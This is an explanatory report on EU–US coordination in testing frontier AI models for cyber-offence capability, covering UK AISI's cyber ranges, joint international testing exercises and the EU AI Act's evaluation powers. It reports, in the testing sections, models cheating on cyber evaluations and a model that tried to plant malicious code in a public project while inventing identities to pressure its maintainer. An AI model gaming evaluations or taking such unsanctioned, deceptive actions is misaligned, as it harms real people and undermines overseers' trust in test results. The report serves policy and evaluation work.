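# EU–US coordination on testing frontier AI models for cyber capabilities

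## What is tested, who tests it, and why access matters

The most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models, can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build most of these models, but attackers could use them against networks anywhere. Since 2021, EU and US officials have looked for ways to test frontier models together, share their findings and agree on standards. Britain, which left the EU in 2020, has come closer to joint testing with the US than any other European country, and much of the public evidence comes from British tests.

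The questions of which authorities get a model before its general release and what EU and US law lets them share recur throughout this history. Both are hard to understand without some idea of what happens in a test.

### From puzzles to a simulated network

A cyber evaluation measures how well a model can find software flaws, exploit them or carry out a simulated attack. The tester connects the model to a computer with security tools. A program called an "agent scaffold" passes the model's commands to the computer and returns the output. The tester sets a goal and then does not intervene while the model works.

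Testing usually begins with isolated challenges called capture the flag, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Scoring is simple because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, grades its challenges by difficulty, from non-expert to expert. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, no model could complete an expert challenge before April 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, solved expert challenges 73% of the time.

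UK AISI also expresses these results in human time, by estimating the length of task that a model completes with 80% reliability. It timed experts on over a third of its challenges and used expert estimates for the rest. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which UK AISI published in May 2026, puts Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, at 16 minutes. In February, the institute had estimated that the figure for the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. By May the scale had nearly stopped working, because Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest challenges, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. Six tasks are also a weak basis for a trend, and the institute lists this among its reasons for doubt.

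Even hard challenges test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines. Testers therefore build cyber ranges, which UK AISI defines as simulated networks of machines, services and vulnerabilities that experts arrange into an attack chain that starts once the intruder has access to the network.

The tester runs the same range several times because a model's actions vary between attempts. The tester also decides whether to include safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account checks that stop a released model from helping with attacks. Runs without safeguards measure what the model can do, while runs with them measure what an ordinary customer could get out of it. A very capable model can still give customers little help with attacks, at least until somebody finds a way around the filters.

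The runs produce a success rate, which the tester has to interpret. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag does not by itself prove a successful attack. The tester has to review the record of what the model did before judging what the rate implies about risk outside the laboratory.

### The Last Ones

One of UK AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack to steal data from a protected internal database on a company network with four segments and about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a scoring scheme that groups the steps into nine milestones, so a run that stalls halfway still gets partial credit. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read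 and write.

| Report | Model | Complete solves | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | none | 16 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | 1 of 10 | 17 |
| July 2026 | Most capable US models | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |

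The April and May figures are UK AISI's own. In July, the institute tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The last two rows come from their joint assessment, which CAISI (2026) published.

The scores of the two Mythos versions on this range do not show, on their own, that the second was better, because ten runs are too few. If we treat the runs as independent trials, three successes in ten fit any underlying success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten fit any rate from about 26% to 88%. The results on Cooling Tower, a range modelled on industrial systems, do suggest that the newer version was better. It solved that range in three of ten attempts, and the earlier version had never finished it.

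For an attacker, a model's exact success rate matters less than whether it is above zero. A model that succeeds three times in ten has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and even Kimi K3's one in ten would give 65%. But these figures apply only if failed attempts have no consequences. That is true in The Last Ones, which has no active defenders or defensive software and does not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. The range's builders also deliberately included a route to the goal. UK AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

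The newest result goes some way towards an answer. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published tests on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has no planted route and does have automated protection on its machines. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. There were 11 such runs for the first model and 12 for the second, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had posted the best result on The Last Ones in a comparison that The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* covered. UK AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks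 UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* recounts. (The five hours of the headline were the fastest run. The median was about 15.)

The significance of this result is less clear. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes UK AISI as saying the findings should be read as "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models could well do better with bigger budgets or a human operator. However, a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so the result is better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can break in. The network also had no active defenders, and the testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons.

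Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the defensive arm of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him warning against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks unaided.

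### What only the developer can supply

Once a model is released, an outside tester can pay to use it like any other customer, but the safeguards stay on. A model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and developers of closed models keep these on their own servers. To test such a model before release, an authority needs the developer to provide access. To measure its full capability, the authority also needs a version without the filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the institute's ability to switch off developers' filters to its standing as a "trusted testing partner", a status that a developer grants and can presumably withdraw.

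Testing a model once may not be enough. The higher Mythos score in May came from a later version with the same name, and the institute notes that such jumps do not always require a new release. An authority that had tested only the April version would have missed the improvement.

Testers do not need a developer to give them access to a model with openly published weights, because anyone can run it on their own machines, but by then nobody can recall it. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed on 8 July. When the British and American testers evaluated Kimi K3, Moonshot AI had launched the model but had not yet published its weights. Because of the way it was hosted, they ran only a selection of their evaluations. Their estimate of its overall cyber capability was based on a single set of 41 tasks and had a wider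 margin of error than their estimates for the other models.

Testers also need computing power and time. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. A dozen such runs would cost about $5,000, which a government can easily afford, but would take three weeks back to back. A tester with a few days before launch must therefore run many copies at once, and only the developer can provide the capacity for an unreleased model. Cutting the runs short would distort the result. Under UK AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 fell short on one of the six longest isolated challenges, but it solved that challenge every time without the cap.

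Developers have reasons to agree to this testing. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* gives the main one, which is that tests for national security risks depend on expertise that governments have and companies lack. For example, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI used early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, to learn how the system's parts fit together. CAISI's team later found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in the released version and combined them into an attack that worked about half the time.

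Testing a model without its filters is also risky, sometimes even when the testers are careful. In July 2026, UK AISI was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models, with the filters off and internet access deliberately allowed. In ten of those runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The institute ran Zero Energy with internet access off.

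### Access to test and access to defend

Officials and press reports often use "access" for two different arrangements. Access to test lets an authority measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Access to defend lets an organisation use a model to find and repair flaws in its own systems, as in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations.

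Scanning software with a model and testing the model itself require different things from the developer and produce different knowledge. A bank that scans its own software with Mythos gets a list of repairs to make. It does not need a simulated network or older models for comparison, and it learns little about how far an attacker could get with the model. An authority can learn this by testing the model, but the test does not fix any servers.

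The same body can test models and use them to protect its own systems. UK AISI runs ranges for testing models, and its *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks it spent using frontier models to look for errors in the set-up of its own cloud systems. But a developer can grant access for one purpose without the other, and an offer of one kind of access may look like an answer to a request for the other. That ambiguity matters in the dispute over European access to Mythos.

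### The public bodies

Only one of the five bodies that recur in the cases, the AI Office, is a regulator. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, which also empowers it to evaluate models itself. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts it among the "enforcement agencies".

The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) advises EU institutions and member states on cyber defence and helps national authorities work together during serious cross-border incidents. It is a civilian agency that does not conduct espionage and has no authority to regulate AI developers.

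CAISI, a research and standards body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce, tests companies' unreleased models under voluntary agreements. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when its name changed and its mission shifted from advancing the science of AI safety to evaluating and enhancing American innovation.

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications for the US government and protects the government's most sensitive networks. A June 2026 executive order also made the NSA responsible for setting the level of cyber capability above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

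The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body inside the British government, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. It gets access to models before launch through agreements with their developers. It has no regulatory powers, so it cannot require access if a developer declines.

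## The first EU–US cooperation on AI testing, 2021–2025

EU and US officials began discussing AI evaluation in the Trade and Technology Council, before any government had an institute for testing frontier models. The two sides set up the council at a summit in Brussels on 15 June 2021, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*. It brought together European commissioners and American cabinet members, and its agenda covered AI, semiconductors, trade and green procurement.

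### The Joint Roadmap

The Trade and Technology Council's main text on AI is the *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI*, dated 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It deals with concerns that predate ChatGPT, namely bias, robustness, interpretability, and whether a system is accurate enough to deploy in a given setting. It mentions the "emergent capabilities of large deep learning systems" once, as a difficulty for evaluators.

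The roadmap provided for three expert groups: one on terminology, one on standards and tools, and one on measuring risks. In the short term they would compare the terms in each side's documents, survey existing standards and settle on a method for tracking AI risks. Later they would fill a public online repository with metrics and methods, and create shared benchmarks.

One item in the roadmap, "interoperable tests and evaluations", came close to joint testing. Under it, the EU and US expected "new joint efforts" to measure how trustworthy AI systems are. The roadmap does not specify who would run the tests, which systems they would test, or how they would get access to them, and it does not mention cyber capabilities.

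It also imposed no obligations. It described what the two sides "intend", "aim" and "expect" to do, without deadlines or a budget, and the planned repository would not constrain either side's regulators. The Council of the European Union's *Revised draft EU-U.S. Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2022) records that the Commission sent the draft to EU member states under a procedure for non-binding instruments.

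Some critics still thought it went too far. *The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) warned that officials would pre-empt legislators if they agreed on definitions before the EU passed its AI Act. A narrow joint definition of "bias", for example, might leave out kinds of discrimination that the EU addresses. Jeanmaire (2023), in *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance*, had the opposite worry, that the council's impact was limited because nothing it agreed was binding. Officials from the Commission and NIST favoured caution, which addressed the consumer advocates' concern but confirmed the limitation Jeanmaire had criticised. The Trade and Technology Council's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023) summarises their message as "retaining full autonomy" and adds that the council would not produce standards.

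The terminology work produced a list of key AI terms with joint definitions, which the EU and US had published and updated by April 2024. The list was only an early step toward running tests, but testers need shared definitions because two laboratories that define "robustness" differently cannot compare their results.

### From Leuven to Washington

The council held its sixth ministerial meeting in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024. By then each side had a body that dealt with advanced models: the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. According to the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), the leaders of the two bodies had briefed each other on their mandates and committed to a "Dialogue" to exchange scientific information on topics such as benchmarks, potential risks and future trends in the technology.

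Press reports made the dialogue sound more ambitious than the joint statement did. Science|Business wrote that the two bodies would work together on tools to evaluate AI models. Trend quoted Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president, as saying "It's not just testing; it's everything that comes with it". She had some grounds for this, since the statement says the dialogue will help carry out the roadmap, which envisaged joint tests. However, the statement's AI section doesn't set out plans for a test, access to models or the handling of confidential results. The US and Britain signed their own testing agreement in the same month.

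The council had shown with semiconductors that it could set up a working exchange of information. It had an early warning system for supply disruptions, which had helped the two sides monitor the gallium and germanium markets, and a system for telling each other about public subsidies. In Leuven they announced that they would extend both for three years. Governments could share this information because they know what subsidies they pay and can watch markets themselves. They did not have the frontier models, which may be part of the reason the AI dialogue stayed with general topics.

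Elizabeth Kelly, director of the US institute, and Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, led the dialogue's first technical meeting at the Department of Commerce on 11 July 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) lists three topics: watermarks and other ways to authenticate AI-generated content, government computing infrastructure, and "AI for societal good", which in practice meant weather modelling. The American experts came from the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the weather and ocean agency NOAA and the State Department. The Europeans included staff of the Commission's research centre and of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. NIST lists no cybersecurity agency from either side among the participants.

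None of the roadmap, the Leuven statement and NIST's account of the July meeting provides for testing an unreleased model. The officials in Washington repeated an ambition from that year's AI summit in Seoul to build an international network for the science of AI safety. The council's future was uncertain. Eunews had reported from Leuven that the meeting there was the council's last before elections on both sides, and that the Commission would say only that the parties would reflect on "possible ways forward".

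### Three laboratories and two open models

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) dates the network's first two joint exercises to meetings in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025.

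The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, which were all the network's members except the United States. The same nine carried out the third exercise, and the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. The AI Office therefore ran cyber tests with foreign partners in 2025, but not with the United States.

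*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of the exercise, which tested agents, meaning models that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. The exercise had two strands. Singapore led the first, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This strand also tested AI models as graders, and they disagreed with human graders in roughly a quarter of cases.

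Britain led the cybersecurity strand. UK AISI, the AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them. The testers tried two open-weight models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on two public collections of capture-the-flag challenges: Cybench, with 40 tasks of professional difficulty, and Intercode, with 79 tasks that proved much easier. The US contributed indirectly, because the testers used a version of Cybench that CAISI had written.

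The laboratories first agreed on a baseline. A model got ten attempts at each task, or 1,190 across the two benchmarks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt and tools for running system commands and Python code. Each laboratory then changed different settings, one at a time, to see how much they affected the score. If a tester's minor choice can change the score, two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

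| What the testers changed | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Benchmark | Largest effect: both models did far worse on Cybench |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | Model E did worse at high settings; Model F changed little |
| Token limit, from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Instructions to the model | No significant effect |
| Removal of one tool | No significant effect overall; models found workarounds |
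| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell up to about five, then levelled off |

With the ordinary instructions and a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. To someone who saw only one benchmark's scores, both models would have seemed fairly capable if it was Intercode and nearly harmless if it was Cybench.

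The models' settings probably explain the temperature result. Model F could choose only among the 64 most probable next tokens, which constrained its output even at high temperatures, while Model E had no such limit. When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, Model E tried far more varied commands, but its average score fell by 39%. The report's closing list of findings mistakenly attributes the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeats the error. The error does little harm when both models are anonymous, but it would be serious in a government assessment of a named product.

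Running out of tokens was a misleading sign that Model E needed more. It used up its entire allowance in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but solved hardly anything new when the testers doubled the limit. The extra tokens didn't help because, as the transcripts show, Model E restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next in more than half of all its attempts. Model F tended to give up early instead. Seah and colleagues advise testers to use a comparable model to find the point where extra tokens stop helping, and to set the limit beyond it. For these two models, that point came before one million tokens. The advice still holds, but the figure is out of date, since GPT-5.5 later had trouble with the same 2.5 million cap.

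The average scores don't show how much results varied between attempts at the same task. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. With one attempt per task, chance would have decided about half of the results. The report suggests that future exercises also count the tasks a model solves at least once in, say, ten attempts, which is often the better measure of cyber risk.

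The least expected finding was that some of the tests were faulty. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test environment in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. In one task, the model had to fetch a file from the internet, but the environment could not find the address, and both models failed all ten times. In another, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which accounted for four failures in ten attempts. A stronger model might have worked around such faults, so they do not invalidate the results. But they can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and a regulator relying on the score alone would not notice.

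The report does not show whether the three laboratories got the same score from the same test. It breaks the results down by model and setting, and its statistical model has no term for the laboratory that ran the test. Officials would need this comparison between laboratories before they could rely on each other's findings.

The exercise has other limits, most of which its participants acknowledge. They tested only two models, the margins of error are wide, and the automated scans of the transcripts produce both false positives and false negatives. They also say they were mainly studying how to test agents rather than the models' capabilities.

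The exercise avoided some of the hardest parts of joint testing. Because the models were open, the laboratories did not have to negotiate with a developer for early access or an unfiltered version. The benchmarks were also public, and nobody had to decide which findings were too sensitive to send to another government. The cybersecurity strand did not include an attack on a simulated network like The Last Ones. The exercise is good evidence that the AI Office could take part in technical work on cyber evaluation, but it does not show whether an American company would have given the office an unreleased model, or whether the US government would have wanted it to.

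### A new American mandate

By the time the network met in Vancouver, American policy had changed. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European governments against excessive regulation of AI, and the US declined to sign the summit's declaration. (Britain did not sign it either.)

On 3 June the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been "used under the guise of national security". The new mandate still included testing. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, and the statement listed cybersecurity as the first example. CAISI was also to evaluate US adversaries'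 AI systems and look for hidden vulnerabilities in them.

CAISI's mandate to represent the US abroad bears directly on Europe. CAISI is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure US "dominance" of international AI standards. In the 2022 roadmap, the EU and the US had planned to lead on standards together. The mandate names the federal departments and the intelligence community as partners in developing evaluation methods. It names no foreign institute, but does not forbid CAISI to work with one.

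CAISI and the AI Office have technical work in common, but the AI Office also supervises American developers under the AI Act, and CAISI has instructions to resist foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome. If CAISI shared a worrying test result with the AI Office, the Office could in principle use it to open a case against an American company. Sharing with UK AISI does not carry that risk because UK AISI is not a regulator.

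The lack of joint testing predates the new mandate. Australia's account of the second exercise, which already leaves out the US, first appeared on 10 February 2025, nearly four months before Lutnick's statement. Neither that account nor the report on the third exercise gives a reason for the American absence. The friendlier dialogue of 2024 had not led to a joint test of an unreleased model either. The new mandate made such a test harder to arrange, but no joint programme existed before it.

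### The network without "safety" in its name

The US stayed in the network, and in December 2025 CAISI hosted the members in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at that meeting, with Britain as its coordinator. CAISI's stated reasons for taking part were partly political. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says CAISI wanted practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

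The members' technical conclusions show little of this. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records their agreement that evaluators should state the purpose of a test before they run it, estimate the uncertainty of the results, check transcripts for problems and describe their methods so that others can repeat the work. Several of these points match lessons that members had learned from problems in the third exercise. The AI Office and CAISI both belong to the network, so they now had some common ground on what makes an evaluation sound.

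The members did not agree on what evaluators should share. They wanted tests to be repeatable but saw that a detailed account of a method could help others reproduce a dangerous capability. This risk is small for public benchmarks but serious for a cyber evaluation of a new frontier model, because the instructions and tools that brought out the model's best performance could help an attacker. A confidential channel between governments would ease the problem, but the consensus document does not propose one.

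In July 2026 the network met in Seoul, alongside another research conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network had completed its first best-practice guidance and was discussing the difficulties of evaluating agents. Both the EU and the US were still members.

In September President Trump told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That autumn CAISI was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but it remained part of NIST, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* claims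 that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent director. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so this claim needs some caution.

On 12 October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. The move would take decisions about cooperation between the AI Office and its American counterpart further from the standards agency with which the Office had opened the dialogue in 2024.

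## The EU's legal power to evaluate AI models

CAISI and UK AISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees. The European Commission has stronger formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and fine a developer that refuses. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said beforehand that from August "access to models will become mandatory" where necessary, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

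The EU's powers to evaluate AI models come from the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that applies directly in every member state. Whether the AI Office can use these powers to obtain a model before general release depends on which models the Act covers and when it starts to cover them.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 100 billion parameters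 and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the AI Office may hear of a model before training is finished. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power. The criteria it lists include the results of capability tests, the number of users and the model's access to tools. This route could matter for cyber capabilities, because a smaller model with good tools may be able to carry out cyberattacks competently.

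Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and respect copyright. For a model with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests that try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

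An open licence does not remove these duties, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but this later deadline does not cover the models with the highest cyber scores because they are all newer.

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission counts cyber offence among the large-scale harms developers must address. Article 55 does not mention cyber ranges or set a score above which a model is too dangerous to sell. The detail is in the Code of Practice.

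### What the Code asks on cyber offence

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Developers can voluntarily use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, and it requires them to assess every such model for cyber offence risk. This includes the risk that a model could enable unskilled people to carry out attacks, or increase the damage that skilled attackers can do.

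Under the Code, developers set their own risk thresholds. Each signatory defines "risk tiers" in measurable terms, usually as capabilities, and explains which level of risk it would accept. It must include at least one tier that its model has not reached and leave a safety margin. It may develop, sell or use the model further only if it judges the risk acceptable. One company could set its threshold at the ability to take over a weakly defended network, and another at the ability to defeat active defenders. In the US, by contrast, the NSA sets the threshold for a covered frontier model.

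Signatories must also use qualified outside evaluators. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they search properly and find nobody suitable. Under the Code, evaluators should have access to a version of the model with few safeguards and adequate time, for example 20 business days. However, the developer chooses the evaluators, and the Code does not make the AI Office one of them.

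A signatory must send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it places a model on the market. The report contains the signatory's test results, its safeguards and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. It may redact the report only where national security law requires it, which could matter if an American developer's results come from classified tests.

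The Code therefore gives the AI Office no time before launch to check the report or run the model. If the office reads on launch day that a model solved a cyber range three times in ten, it has to trust the developer's choice of range, token limit and number of attempts.

Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the Code's signatories. Amazon also signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers cyber offence. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must demonstrate compliance another way, and the Commission has warned them to expect more questions.

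### One evaluation, from request to fine

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* details the procedure that the Act only outlines. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

If the AI Office suspects that a model on sale in Europe is better at cyberattacks than its developer has reported, it can begin with a "structured dialogue", an informal exchange about the developer's testing and safeguards. The Commission can then use Article 91 to request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge compliance. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The developer must answer, and the Commission can fine it for not replying or for giving a misleading reply.

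If the provider's documents are inadequate, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. The AI Office must first consult the Board, where the member states are represented. For a model with systemic risk, the AI Office can also open an evaluation to investigate the risk without first finding the documents inadequate. It would do so especially after an alert from the Scientific Panel, which the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* describes as a group of 60 independent experts.

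The AI Office can use its own staff or appoint outside experts. The implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an expert has had contracts with any developer in the previous 12 months. This is sensible, but it may shrink an already small pool, since many people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them. However, commercial ties do not automatically disqualify an expert, and the Commission can appoint panel members without a public call.

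Next the Commission issues a decision that specifies the access it wants. The range is wide:

- use of the model through a programming interface;
- the source code and the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model runs;
- any level of access that the developer's own employees have.

The developer must also ensure that no technical constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation. The regulation does not mention safety filters, but this wording gives the Commission a good basis for demanding a version without them. The Commission can also set a minimum speed and capacity, which would let testers run many copies of a cyber range at once. It can make the developer switch off logging to keep the company from learning which tasks the AI Office used and training its next model on them.

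On paper, the EU's legal power to evaluate AI models goes further than the voluntary access UK AISI gets. But the rules do not specify how long an evaluation may take or which methods the AI Office should use, and nobody has yet used this power on a frontier model.

If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93 it can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may then make binding.

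Article 93 is oddly drafted. It lets the Commission request measures to comply with Article 53, on documentation and copyright, and Article 54, on representatives in the EU, but not Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. Read literally, it requires the Commission to have the results of an evaluation before ordering a developer to mitigate a cyber risk, but allows the more drastic step of ordering a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably still expect the Commission to show why a milder step was not enough.

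The Commission can impose fines only through separate proceedings. It sends the developer its preliminary findings, and the developer has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents behind the findings, some of them only through outside lawyers and experts. Under Article 101, the fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

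The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. A request for information or access restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years plus any time spent in court. These limits are very long for models that improve within weeks. In an emergency, the Commission can take interim measures before proceedings begin, including blocking a model's sale. To do so, it needs only an urgent risk of serious damage and a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act.

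### What the Act reaches before a European launch

All of this applies only to models on the EU market. The Act covers a "provider", which Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* defines as one that develops a model and places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations*, excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A frontier model can be dangerous well before it reaches the market, and it may never be released there.

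The Act imposes no duties on a developer for a model it sells in the US but withholds from Europe, even if criminals use that model against a European hospital. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, if the developer has clearly ruled out European use and another company builds the model into a product for the EU anyway, that second company counts as the provider and takes on those duties. But it may be an ordinary customer without the weights or an unfiltered version, in which case it could not give the AI Office the access a full evaluation needs. Strict enforcement could also lead developers to launch later in Europe, and until they did, the AI Office would have no right to test a model that attackers elsewhere could already use.

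Release to a few partners is harder to classify. The Act treats a model as on the market once somebody supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. It sets no minimum number of customers, so giving access to a single European company could be enough, while a programme limited to American partners would probably fall outside. A developer could argue that a limited preview is still testing, and EU product law does not generally treat a prototype handed over for testing as placed on the market. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview raised this question, and the answer probably depends on the terms of each partner's access.

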